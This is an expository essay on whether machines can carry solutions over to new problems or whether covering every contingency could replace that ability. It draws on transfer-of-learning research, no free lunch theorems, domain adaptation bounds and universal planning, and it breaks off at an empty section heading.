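# Can machines carry solutions over to new problems, and can covering every case replace that ability?

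## What transfer and contingency coverage mean

Transfer is the use of a method learned on one problem to solve a different problem. Psychologists have studied it in people for over a century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to know whether machines can do it too. The answer is important for machines that act without a person at the controls, such as driverless cars and some weapons, because they eventually meet a situation that nobody planned for. Designers can also try to anticipate such situations and prepare a response to each one. Contingency coverage is the extent to which they have succeeded. Whether machines can transfer and whether enough coverage makes transfer unnecessary are separate questions.

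A driver comes to a crossroads where a power cut has turned off the traffic lights. She has never seen this happen and remembers no rule for it, but she has driven through plenty of four-way stops, the North American junctions where every approach has a stop sign and drivers go in the order they arrived. So she treats the crossroads as a four-way stop. She would be right in California, where the rule in the DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* is to stop as if there were stop signs in all directions, then go when it is safe.

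The designers of a driverless car at the same junction may have prepared its response beforehand, as Waymo did for the cars in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Or the car may have no entry for dead signals and work out the answer from another rule, such as that everyone stops and takes turns when nothing assigns priority. Or it may have neither a stored answer nor a rule that supplies one, as with software that keeps driving because it detects no red light. An onlooker could not tell a stored answer from one the car worked out, and this causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

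### Heuristics and transfer

"Treat it like a four-way stop" is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that guides the search for a solution without guaranteeing one. According to Lancaster University's *Heuristic*, heuristics are meant to save time, but the answer may not be the best one, or may not come at all. A heuristic also needs a condition if it is to guide action and not merely explain a success afterwards. Lenat (1982) concluded in *The Nature of Heuristics* that each one must have an if-part, which picks out the situations it suits, and a then-part, which gives the action.

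Lenat explained why a rule from one situation might work in another by appealing to a kind of continuity in the world. He described a function, Appropriateness(action, situation), that measures how well an action suits a situation. If its value changes slowly as the action or the situation changes, then an action that worked once will probably work in similar situations, and so will similar actions. Lenat offered this as a metaphor, because situations vary along many dimensions at once, and claimed only that acting as though it were true is often useful. It is not useful when there is no data, because nobody can then form or check a heuristic. If the world changes abruptly, a heuristic may never hold, and if it changes smoothly but fast, the heuristic goes out of date before it has been much use.

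A machine could transfer a method to a new problem and still fail, as a driver can in another country. Under Rule 176 of the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, British drivers must treat a junction with dead lights as unmarked and proceed with great care, but they don't all have to stop. A Californian who applies the four-way stop in Leeds has transferred a method and got a slightly wrong answer. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, use the term negative transfer for learning in one context that makes performance in another worse.

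There is no sharp line between transfer and ordinary learning. Perkins and Salomon point out that people always use a skill at a different time from when they practiced it, and often in a different place, so all learning involves a little transfer. The term only makes sense as a contrast between performance in the context where the learning took place and performance outside it.

Near transfer applies a solution to a problem that resembles the original on the surface, while far transfer applies it to a problem that shares only the original's underlying structure. Going from a four-way stop to a dead traffic signal is near transfer, since both are crossroads with cars waiting. So is going from driving a car to driving a rented truck, one of Perkins and Salomon's examples. It would be far transfer if the same driver settled a quarrel over a shared laboratory instrument by making everyone stop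 and then go in order of arrival. No one has a precise way to measure this distance. Perkins and Salomon treat near and far as intuitive notions, and *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) rejects any single figure for how much far transfer occurs because its framework has nine separate dimensions of transfer.

The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes an early theory that transfer depends on the particular facts and skills two tasks share. Perkins and Salomon keep the idea but allow what is shared to be very abstract. For example, arteries and power lines both have to deliver something, blood or electricity, to a region point by point. They also describe two mechanisms of transfer. On the "low road", familiar cues trigger a well-practised habit. On the "high road", a person deliberately looks for the general pattern and searches memory for something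 that fits it. The driver at the dark junction might have braked out of habit when she saw other cars hesitating, or she might have asked herself who goes first when nothing indicates whose turn it is.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to define transfer. A driver who edges forward, catches another driver's eye and waves him through has not copied the four-way-stop procedure, though years of driving through junctions surely helped. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, the classic definition is too narrow because it counts many cases as failures only because people did not repeat an old procedure exactly. A broader definition would have to apply to machines too, and would make transfer easier to find in them.

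### Contingencies, coverage and novelty

A contingency is a situation, such as the dead signal, that may arise while a system operates and that calls for a particular response. Contingency coverage is the share of possible situations, counted or weighted by probability, for which someone prepared or tested a suitable response in advance.

Counting and weighting can give very different numbers. Suppose (the figures are invented) that engineers list 1,000 kinds of junction situation and prepare responses to 900 of them. Counted, coverage is 90 per cent. But suppose the 100 missing kinds are rare, and together account for one junction crossing in 10,000. Weighted coverage adds up the probability p(s) of every situation s that has a prepared response:

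coverage = Σ p(s) = 1 − 0.0001 = 99.99 per cent.

Even with 99.99% coverage, a fleet that crosses a million junctions a day would meet about 100 uncovered situations daily. These would come in clusters, because a power cut turns off the traffic signals across a whole district at once.

Both sums need a list of situations. In a closed task, people can list all the possible situations beforehand, at least in principle. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 positions that can arise in play, and a program can easily store a move for each. Chess is also closed because its rules fix every position that can occur, although nobody could write them all out. Driving on public roads is an open task, where no such list is possible. The situations that may arise at a junction are unlimited, so the counted share has no denominator, and engineers can only guess the probability of the situations they left out. They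 can, however, restrict the task. A shuttle that runs only on a private track with no signals loses no coverage by lacking a response to dead signals.

Prepared responses also tend to accumulate exceptions. The New York State Senate's *Traffic-control signals; malfunction* contains much the same duty to stop as the Californian rule, except where a police officer directs the driver to proceed. An engineer who stores the rule has to store that exception too.

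Run-time reasoning means working out what to do during operation instead of looking up a stored answer. It overlaps with transfer, but a system can have either without the other. A chess program that searches through possible moves reasons at run time but need not use anything from another problem. In low-road transfer, a person carries a habit over to a new situation with hardly any reasoning.

Novelty is a change in the task or its surroundings that neither the designers nor the training data anticipated. A dead traffic signal, however rare, is a contingency rather than a novelty for a car with a stored response to it. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, gives the example of an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that strays into a new region. There it may find unfamiliar kelp that fouls its propellers, currents that drag it off course,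 and a volcanic vent whose chemistry degrades its batteries. Langley sorts novelties by what has changed: the space and the conditions across it, the kinds of object in it, the processes at work, or the constraints, which include social norms such as stopping at red lights. The Californian in Leeds has run into a changed norm, which is easy to miss because the junction may look no different.

Transfer is only one way of coping with novelty. *Analogy and metareasoning* (Goel, Fitzgerald and Parashar, 2020) distinguishes four. The driver could try something and correct it after a near miss. She could copy the car in front or ask her passenger. She could recall a similar case and adapt it, which is analogy and comes closest to transfer. Or she could notice that her rule "obey the light" has failed, work out why and repair it, which the paper calls metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning.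 A machine that was poor at analogy might still get across the junction using one of the other methods.

### The argument under examination

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People carry heuristics over from one problem to another.
2. Machines do not.
3. Complex open tasks require this ability.
4. Therefore machines are limited in complex open tasks, unless their designers have covered every contingency beforehand.

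Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017) gives a military version: computers can outdo people at some skill-based and rule-based tasks, while people do better when a situation requires judgement and knowledge under significant uncertainty. Langley disputes the escape clause in line 4. Engineers can write a system's expertise by hand or have the system learn it from a large training set, but in Langley's view neither method is enough when a system meets a situation for which its expertise is incomplete or wrong, as every system in the field eventually will. Langley's remedy, though, is to build machines that detect the change, find the fault in their expertise and revise it. On that reading, premise 2 describes the machines of 2019, not machines in general. Evidence about present systems can't establish that no machine ever transfers, although it could refute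 that claim.

To test premise 1, experiments on people need to measure how often they carry a heuristic over to new problems, because knowing only that they can is not much of a standard for machines. A reader's letter in the Bainbridge Review's *If light's out, it's 4-way stop* (2024) describes a dead signal where every other driver went through at almost normal speed. This is only one anecdote, but it is a reason not to compare machines with an ideal driver. Testing premise 2 requires experiments on machines, using problems that differ from their training in some known way. Theoretical arguments also matter, mainly if the premise means that machines could never transfer solutions.

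Premise 3 is a claim about tasks, so evidence from deployed systems can support or undermine it. A machine that did well for years in an open task without carrying solutions over to new problems would be a counterexample. Assessing the escape clause requires calculating how many contingencies there are and what it takes to store a response to each. It also requires examining how the people who approve aircraft, cars and weapons handle the problem in practice.

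By definition, nobody can list every situation in an open task, so on a strict reading the exception never applies to the tasks that the argument is about. It can apply only if "every contingency" means something weaker. It might mean situations that make up enough of the total probability, or every broad class of situation, with a default for the rest, such as a car pulling over and stopping, provided that the default is suitable wherever it is used.

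### Performing well, and showing it beforehand

People who argue about autonomous machines often confuse three claims: that a machine performs well, that it does so for a reason that would carry over to other problems, and that someone has shown in advance that it will perform well.

The cars at the dark junction show the difference between transfer and contingency coverage. The car with the stored entry performs well there, but its entry covers only dead signals and doesn't match a signal stuck on green in all four directions. The car that works from "nothing assigns priority" has a better chance with that signal, provided it can tell that the greens conflict. An inspector may well prefer the stored entry, because they can read and test it. The other car has no such entry, so the inspector has to trust its derivation in situations that nobody has tried. The car that transfers better may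 therefore be harder to approve, while the shuttle on its private track transfers nothing and could get approval without much trouble.

### How training blurs the line

All this assumes that an observer can tell a prepared response from a transferred one. That is hard with systems that learn from very large amounts of data, because of how they learn.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour. It follows a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state it might encounter. Training changes the policy to raise the expected total reward. A car in a simulator might gain one point for each junction it clears and lose a hundred for a collision. Over many runs, its policy shifts towards actions that lead to high totals. Goel and colleagues describe the method as general-purpose and often effective, but say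 it needs a lot of computation. Langley objected that it needs millions of runs, which is impractical for a physical machine without a simulator.

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of one. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. During training, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce −log p, a penalty that is large when p is small. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They then train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, with rewards that come from people's ratings or from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. In ordinary use,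 the parameters then stay fixed, so the model can receive new information only through the text it is given.

Nobody writes a list of contingencies for a model trained on web text, but its training data quite possibly includes the dead-signal rule in dozens of wordings, since the Californian handbook, the New York statute and the Highway Code are all on the open web. Someone who asks the model about a dead signal and gets the right answer may mistake recall for transfer if the problem is new to them but was covered in the training data.

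It would be just as hasty to call every right answer a lookup. A model does not store exact copies of most passages it was trained on. Its parameters may retain something closer to the general rule from thousands of texts about junctions, which would also apply to a dead signal at a ferry ramp that no text describes. There are many cases between a remembered sentence and a bare shared structure, such as the same problem in other words, with other names, or in another setting.

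Perkins and Salomon's contrast between the context of learning and the context of use is the right test here, but applying it requires knowing the context of learning. That is fairly easy to find out for a driver. For a language model, it is a large part of what people have published, and developers seldom disclose exactly which part. Experimenters can get around this by writing problems after the collection of training text has ended, or by changing the rules of a familiar task so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. They can also train a small model on data they chose themselves, but they then learn less about the large models that people use.

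Coverage also becomes harder to measure. A model may have a suitable response to most of the situations it will encounter without its developers knowing which ones. That may be enough for the model to perform well, but a response nobody knows about does little to support approval in advance until someone tests it.

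## Arguments about whether machines can transfer solutions

The strong form of premise 2, that machines could never carry heuristics over to new problems, needs a theoretical argument. People usually cite a family of theorems known as "no free lunch".

### No free lunch

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) studied search methods, which are programs that try candidate solutions one after another to find a good one. They proved that any two methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. A method that beats blind guessing on some problems must therefore do worse than guessing, on average, on the rest. Over all problems, even a program that always moves towards better solutions does no better on average than one that always moves towards worse ones.

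An example with three boxes shows why. Each box contains a prize or nothing, so there are eight possible layouts. A searcher may open two boxes and wins if either contains a prize. Method A is to open boxes 1 and 2, and method B is to open boxes 1 and 3.

| Method | Wins where boxes 1 and 2 match (4 layouts) | Wins where boxes 1 and 2 differ (4 layouts) | Total wins (8 layouts) |
|---|---|---|---|
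| A: open 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B: open 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A cleverer plan doesn't help, because a searcher who finds the first box empty has to pick one of the other two, and either one will be empty in half of the remaining layouts.

Suppose that all the boxes come from a factory that always puts the same thing in boxes 1 and 2. Then only the first column of wins counts, and B does better because A wastes its second turn on a box with the same contents as the first. Someone who noticed the pattern in Monday's boxes could use method B on Tuesday's, which would be a very modest case of transfer. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't matter here because the factory never produces the layouts on which B would lose its advantage.

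Wolpert and Macready similarly concluded that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on. But they warned that knowing only that the problems have some structure is no reason to prefer one method, because someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the method. A factory that always filled boxes 1 and 2 differently would have structure too, and would favour A.

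A machine might get this knowledge from earlier problems, as people seem to. But *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves by counting that the same difficulty arises in learning from a series of problems. In its example, an unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, but a cubic formula that fits the same three observations gives 9. For each of the 19 possible values at 0, about 15 quintillion functions fit the observations. The same count applies when each whole function is the answer to one problem in a series, so however many problems a learner has solved, every possible function remains equally consistent with being the next answer.

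Past experience therefore can't be the ultimate reason for expecting anything about a new problem. A learner must start with some preference among the possibilities, which researchers call an inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to evolution by imagining a population of creatures, each born to compute one function. Each day brings a test input, and the creatures that get it wrong die. If the first generation contains all functions in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. They do better only if simple functions were more common at the start, which is plausible where simple chemical machinery computes them.

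Human brains need a starting bias as much as computers do, which counts against using the no free lunch theorem to separate machines from people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from the theorem that "general learning" has no meaning apart from a particular distribution of tasks. That is correct, but the driver at the dark junction isn't a general learner in that sense either. She is good at the kinds of problem that turn up on Earth, and a machine would only have to match her on those.

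Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that those problems share a lot of structure. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Nearly all random data is incompressible. Fewer than one random string of bits in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets compress well, and neural networks favour compressible data. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables about flight delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks generalized to unseen rows, although the images had no spatial structure. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences with simple formulas, as did untrained language models with random parameters.

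These results undermine the idea that every domain needs its own specially built learner, but they don't amount to transfer in the sense that matters here. A learning method can work on both flights and clicks without using anything it learned about flights to predict clicks.

### A limit on the error

For one kind of task, sorting items into two classes, there is a formula for how badly a learned rule can do when it moves to new data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, take the example of a spam filter that learned from the email of a group of current users (the source) and now has to work for a new user (the target). They proved that, for any rule the filter might use,

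target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ,

plus a correction for estimating d from a limited sample of emails.

The distance d measures how much the two sets of mail differ, using only the rules available to the filter. Two rules may disagree more often on one set than on the other, and d is twice the largest gap between those two disagreement rates for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates on the old and new mail for the single rule that makes this sum smallest.

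In an invented example, the filter misclassifies 2% of the old mail. The two rules whose disagreement rate changes most between the old and new mail disagree on 5% of the old and 13% of the new, so ½d is 8 percentage points. The best joint rule misclassifies 1% of the old mail and 3% of the new, so λ is 4 points. The filter will therefore misclassify at most 2 + 8 + 4 = 14% of the new user's messages.

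The correction can be as large as the other terms. It depends on how flexible the available rules are. Theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of only 10 and a million unlabelled emails from each side, the correction adds nearly 7 points at 95% confidence.

λ is the term to worry about. Suppose the new user works for an online pharmacy and wants to read the offers of cheap pills that everyone else calls spam, and that these offers make up 30% of all mail. The old and new mail could be identical, making d zero. But any single rule will misclassify the offers for either the new user or everyone else, so λ is at least 30 points. If the joint rule makes no other mistakes, the limit on the filter's error is 32%, and the old filter would get about that much of the new user's mail wrong.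 Engineers can estimate d without labels, by training a classifier to tell old mail from new, but they can't estimate λ until someone labels some of the new user's mail. The Californian at the junction in Leeds has the same problem, because the road looks familiar but the rule has changed.

Even a few labels from the new user help. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed learners that weight errors on the source data and the target data separately. In their tests on sentiment classification (deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable), suitably chosen weights gave better results than using either dataset alone or weighting every example equally.

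So transfer is possible under conditions that mathematicians can state exactly. However, the formula gives only an upper limit, so a high limit doesn't prove that a rule will fail. The formula also covers only near transfer, where the task stays the same and the data changes. It doesn't apply to a person who uses a traffic rule to settle a quarrel over a laboratory instrument, because no one has defined a set of rules that covers both situations.

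### Skill that data can buy

A system can do well on a task without generalizing. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, based his definition of intelligence on this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. His measure roughly divides the difficulty of the generalization by the sum of the system's built-in knowledge and practice. The difficulty depends on how far the tasks differ from what the system has already met. A system therefore scores highly if it masters unfamiliar tasks with little built-in knowledge and little practice.

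Without that division, Chollet argued, developers could reach any level of skill by supplying unlimited training data or writing the answers into the program, and the score would not show how little the system could do by itself. A noughts-and-crosses program that stores a good move for every position plays perfectly. Its table is useless on a larger board where four in a row wins, whereas a child who knows the old game would at least start by trying to block lines.

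Ebtekar and colleagues prove a similar result about prediction. Their ideal learner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Another predictor can beat this ideal only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, so it serves only as a standard of comparison.

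Chollet's definition is harder to apply to a language model. If the trillions of tokens from training count as practice, the model is a very inefficient learner. If they count as built-in knowledge, and only the few examples that a user types in count as practice, the model needs remarkably little practice but starts with an enormous amount of knowledge. The same difficulty arises with people, because evolution prepared their brains before they learned anything. Chollet's ARC puzzles, which were meant to apply the definition, require little built-in knowledge and give only a few examples of each rule.

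People may also value efficiency because they have no choice. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human intelligence to three limits. People get less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime and can't wait to see thousands of tigers before learning to recognize one, so they rely on strong starting biases. They have one brain with a fixed amount of computing power, so they break problems into parts and reuse partial solutions. And they can't copy what they know directly into anyone else's head, so they teach, write and talk.

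Machines are often free of these limits. By Griffiths's calculation, someone would have to talk non-stop for over 5,000 years to produce as many words as GPT-3's training text contained. Griffiths also compares two ways of solving a Rubik's cube. The shortest solutions never take more than 20 moves, but they have little pattern to them, and Griffiths describes them as sitting in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorized sequences and intermediate goals such as finishing one side first. Their method fits in a short booklet. (The lookup table is an idealization, since the cube has about 43 quintillion positions and practical programs combine much smaller tables with search.)

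On this account, a machine that doesn't reuse solutions may have had no need to, which doesn't mean it can't. Griffiths expects machines to become more like people where data is scarce or where they have to adapt quickly to a new user. Language models also have limited storage and can't keep most of their training text word for word, so training rewards any general rule that replaces many separate facts. Experiments are needed to show how far this pressure leads to reusable methods.

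### More with less, or more with more

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, treat economy as the defining feature of intelligence. They distinguish capability, which is success at particular tasks, from intelligence, which solves many kinds of problem with a few compact ideas and small modifications of them. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less" and a growing collection of separate abilities as doing "more with more". Their model case is the inverse square law, under which doubling the distance from a source reduces its effect to a quarter, whether the effect is gravity, the pull of an electric charge or the intensity of a sound. A pocket calculator contains many efficient procedures for arithmetic, but it can't draw an analogy between them or turn one into something new. A gifted mathematician can do both, despite often being poor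 at arithmetic.

Based on the evidence available in 2025, Krakauer and colleagues judged that language models showed capability rather than intelligence. They saw little reason to expect intelligence from systems that developers had trained towards one benchmark after another. They acknowledged some evidence of wider generalization, such as models trained on language that could extend a series of numbers from a physical system without further training. AI systems have since proved long-open mathematical conjectures, which makes the contrast with mathematicians harder to maintain, although a correct proof doesn't show how efficiently the system found it.

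Krakauer and colleagues also point out that people can learn from a sentence of instruction what monkeys learn only through long trial and error, and write that nobody has demonstrated the equivalent in a language model. Whether that is right depends on what counts as equivalent, since a model can follow a new rule in its prompt immediately, with no change to its parameters. Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of a new and simpler organization inside the network, which good performance alone doesn't provide.

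In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that most people would fail this test. Kilov cites studies in which experts lost their advantage after small changes to a familiar task, and argues that human expertise is itself a huge store of specialized responses. Experts look flexible because they have seen so many variations that they recognize cases an onlooker would think were new. If this counts as intelligence in a surgeon or a chess master, then in Kilov's view it should also count in a machine made of millions of narrow modules, which Kilov calls an "archipelago of experts".

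Kilov accepts that scientists really did transfer the inverse square law from one domain to another, but suspects that luck explains much of the success of people who make several such discoveries. If ten thousand people each toss a coin twenty times, some will get fifteen or more heads by chance. Kilov puts the number at about ten, but it is actually about 200, which helps the argument. Luck can at most explain who succeeds, though. Wondering whether electric charges follow the same law as gravity was still an act of transfer, however many other analogies had failed.

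The two sides could agree on all the facts about experts and still disagree about what to call intelligence. The argument about machines depends more on those facts than on the word. If Kilov is right, premise 3 is doubtful, because human experts would manage complex tasks mostly without carrying solutions over to new problems. Machines could then do the same with a large enough store of solutions.

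But Kilov's evidence also shows what a store can't do. An expert whose skill breaks down when the rules change is poorly prepared for an open task, where the rules will eventually change. An archipelago could add an island for each change, but only after someone had met the change and learned how to deal with it. Kilov also gives a reason to see storing and transferring as less opposed. A person using an analogy needs enough knowledge of the new subject to see which analogy fits, and then more knowledge to apply it correctly. On this view, a large store of particular knowledge helps make transfer possible, in machines as much as in people.

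### Abduction and command in war

In war, stored responses can be unreliable because major wars are rare and enemies try to do the unexpected. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, go further and claim that there is a logical barrier. They argue that command decisions require abduction, that machine learning relies on induction, and that neither kind of inference can replace the other. They conclude that more data and computing power will not overcome AI's limited usefulness in command.

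Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are true. Induction extends a pattern from known cases to others. Abduction infers an explanation from evidence. *Knowledge Engineering in Chemistry* describes abduction as reasoning from imagination and best guess, and says it is widely accepted to be the hardest of the three to build into AI.

Suppose a commander hears that enemy engineers moved bridging equipment up to a river overnight, which could mean an attack, a feint or an exercise. Beforehand, the commander put the chances of these at 20%, 10% and 70%, and expected such a move in 60% of attacks, 60% of feints and 5% of exercises. Multiplying each pair of figures gives 0.12, 0.06 and 0.035. Dividing each by their total, 0.215, gives new probabilities of 56% for an attack, 28% for a feint and 16% for an exercise. Any computer can do this, but coming up with an explanation that wasn't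 on the list is harder, for example that the enemy wants to evacuate troops stranded on the near bank.

Ebtekar and colleagues partly support Hunter and Bowen. They observe that both main schools of statistics rely on people to supply the hypotheses, either as a complete set of starting probabilities or as a series of guesses to test. But their ideal learner, Solomonoff induction, begins with every explanation that a computer program could express, so it comes up with a new one by giving more weight to one it already has. No real machine can do that in full. Still, it means that the border between induction and abduction is not a fixed feature of logic, although the claim about military command requires it to be.

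In their notes, Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle they identify, and cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering can imitate any computer program. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. A procedure can still be right in most cases that come up, and there is no reason to think that generals can solve the rest.

The bigger weakness is the inference from how a system learns to how it reasons afterwards. Training can fairly be called a form of induction, since it adjusts parameters to fit examples, but the system it produces may do something else when it runs. Natural selection, for example, produced people who explain things, although it worked only by discarding whatever failed and involved no explanations.

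Predicting text could reward abduction, which is inferring what would explain the evidence. Medical journals print case reports that list a patient's symptoms and test results and then name the disease. During training, a language model receives a smaller penalty if it gives the right diagnosis a high probability before reaching it. The model could do that by working out which disease would explain the symptoms, or by relying on phrases that tend to appear near certain diagnoses. The penalty is the same either way, so the training method doesn't determine which one the model learns.

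Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on lists of legal moves from the board game Othello. Nothing in its data described the board, yet its internal activity came to represent the position of the pieces. The position determines which moves are legal, so recovering it from the moves has something in common with explanation. However, another study found that the supposed model of the board amounted to a large bag of heuristics, and Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence that the network used it to predict moves to be weak. Even so, researchers had to examine the trained network to find out what it had learned, because the training method alone could not have told them.

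Some writers apply the labels differently. *The Incalculability of the Generated Text* reports the theorist Luciana Parisi's view that machine learning relies on abduction as well as induction. This label proves no more about a particular trained system than Hunter and Bowen's does.

A better argument that more data won't be enough comes from the spam filter. More records of past wars may reduce a system's error on past wars, but they don't change λ, the term that grows when familiar evidence acquires a new meaning. Deception aims to give evidence a new meaning. When an enemy stages a convincing feint, the scene looks just as it did before, but the signs of an attack now mean something else. Data from the present war, or from opponents who practise deception in training, could help because it changes what the system learns from. Human commanders face the same danger, because they too have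 learned from past wars.

There is very little field evidence on these questions. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* reviewed 20 military decision aids that use reinforcement learning. Fourteen were theoretical, six were proofs of concept, and none had been field-tested. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, considers COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action for military staffs. He accepts that AI can speed up planning and reduce the staff's workload, but draws on Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century theorist of war, to warn against relying too heavily on its numbers. This warning applies whatever machines can infer, since a staff can put too much trust even in a system that reasons well.

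## Arguments about plans that cover every case

A machine would not need to carry solutions over to new problems if its designers had covered every case beforehand. In the late 1980s, researchers who built planning programs for robots argued about whether anyone could do that. Philosophers were already discussing a more extreme machine that would hold a whole conversation by looking up stored replies.

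### A reaction for every situation

Planning programs of the time took a starting situation and a goal, and searched for a sequence of actions leading from one to the other. If someone moved a block while the robot was carrying out the actions, the plan no longer fitted the situation. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed universal plans, which have a goal but no fixed starting situation, and assign an action to every state the robot could be in.

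The planner builds it from descriptions of the robot's actions, which list what must be true before each action and what will be true afterwards. Suppose the goal is to have block A on block B. Putting A there requires A in the gripper and nothing on B. Getting A into the gripper requires an empty gripper and nothing on A. Working backwards like this leads to a list of tests, simplified here:

1. If A is on B, stop.
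2. If the gripper holds A and nothing is on B, put A on B.
3. If the gripper holds any block, put it on the table.
4. If something is on B, pick up the top block of that stack.
5. If something is on A, pick up the top block of that stack.
6. Otherwise, pick up A.

The robot acts on the first line that applies, then starts again from the top. Schoppers imagined a baby knocking the blocks over. That would make an ordinary plan fail, but here the baby's interference only changes which line applies next.

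The scheme used search as well as lookup. In a doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), Schoppers described a robot that, before any planning, could usually find something to do by searching its action descriptions. But it might act too late or do the wrong thing. The planner then added rules as advice, to help the robot act without searching and avoid known pitfalls.

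Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, found plans that cover every case interesting because a robot using one could recover from unexpected events, but judged them too large for practical use. Kaelbling's system, Gapps, turned a programmer's rules for breaking goals into smaller goals into a circuit with a short, fixed reaction time. The circuit did no planning while running, which Kaelbling thought acceptable because most of what any agent does is routine. If no rule applied, the circuit output an error signal for the programmer.

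### Ginsberg's count

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg tried to show that the size of universal plans was a problem in principle. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions, meaning actions the agent can carry out immediately, which excludes stopping to think.

A car at a junction might make three yes/no observations: whether the signal is lit, whether another car is waiting and whether someone is on the crossing. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations. A plan assigns "stop" or "go" to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible plans, and writing one out in full takes eight bits. There are only 16 four-bit descriptions, so at least 240 of the 256 plans can't be described in four bits.

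With n yes-or-no observations, there are 2ⁿ situations and 2^(2ⁿ) stop-or-go plans. The number of plans grows much faster than the number of situations, so the share of plans that can have a short description falls very quickly as n increases.

Ginsberg measured the length of a description by the number of gates in an electronic circuit. A gate has two yes/no inputs and one output. There are four combinations of inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 types of gate. To specify a circuit with g gates, an engineer has to choose a type for each gate and say where each of its two inputs comes from, which can be any of the g gates or n sensors. The circuit's final output also needs a source. That allows at most

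16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

circuits with one output. For there to be as many circuits as plans, g has to be on the order of 2ⁿ. (More exactly, it is about 2ⁿ divided by 2n, which makes little difference when n is large.) The following figures are for stop-or-go plans.

| | 40 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 1.1 trillion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Full table, at one bit per situation | 137 gigabytes | 1.6 × 10²⁰ gigabytes |
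| Gates needed for a typical plan | 15 billion | 6.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Time to fill in the table at a billion entries a second | 18 minutes | 40 trillion years |

The table for 40 yes/no observations would fit on a memory card today. The table for 100 would take nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe to fill in, even though 100 yes/no observations of a road hold only as much information as one black-and-white picture ten pixels wide and ten pixels high.

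Those times also apply only if a computer already has the right entries. If engineers had to find each entry with a one-second trial on the road, even the smaller table would take 35,000 years.

Ginsberg pointed out that even a rougher plan, which lumps all the actions together so that the circuit outputs only whether to act, still takes on the order of 2ⁿ gates. The stop-or-go figures above are for this simplest case.

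As Ginsberg stated, the count assumes that the sensors are independent, so every combination of readings can occur, and that the readings are enough to determine the right action.

Ginsberg meant his examples to show that real tasks are nearly as bad as the average one. One task was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and he considered it impractical to specify an action for each. It is practical now, because nine blocks can form stacks in 4,596,553 ways and a phone could easily store an action for each, although every extra block multiplies the number by more than ten.

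The baby is a better example. If it kept moving the first block while the robot fetched the second, Ginsberg would eventually try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once, putting the second one down first, or locking the baby in the bathroom. His choice would depend on where the baby was and whose it was, since people can discipline their own baby more effectively than someone else's. None of this appears in a description of the blocks. The planner fails because nobody thought that a baby's parents were relevant, which has little to do with the number of cases.

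Ginsberg also noticed that his counting argument applied to the planning programs he favored. A computer running such a program is also a collection of gates, so if most plans need an impossibly large circuit, no planning program can produce them either. He replied that people do solve such problems by "figuring out what to do", and that a program might imitate them, provided the world behaves predictably. But if the world is predictable enough for a planner to succeed, a universal plan might also be much smaller than the average. Arguments that use the no free lunch theorem against machines have the same weakness.

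He ended by conceding that his argument did not rule out designers preparing for every contingency with a fair chance of happening, and even for the "vaguely likely" ones. For anything else, the agent must either plan again when it happens or remain limited by its designers' earlier decisions.

### Structure and state

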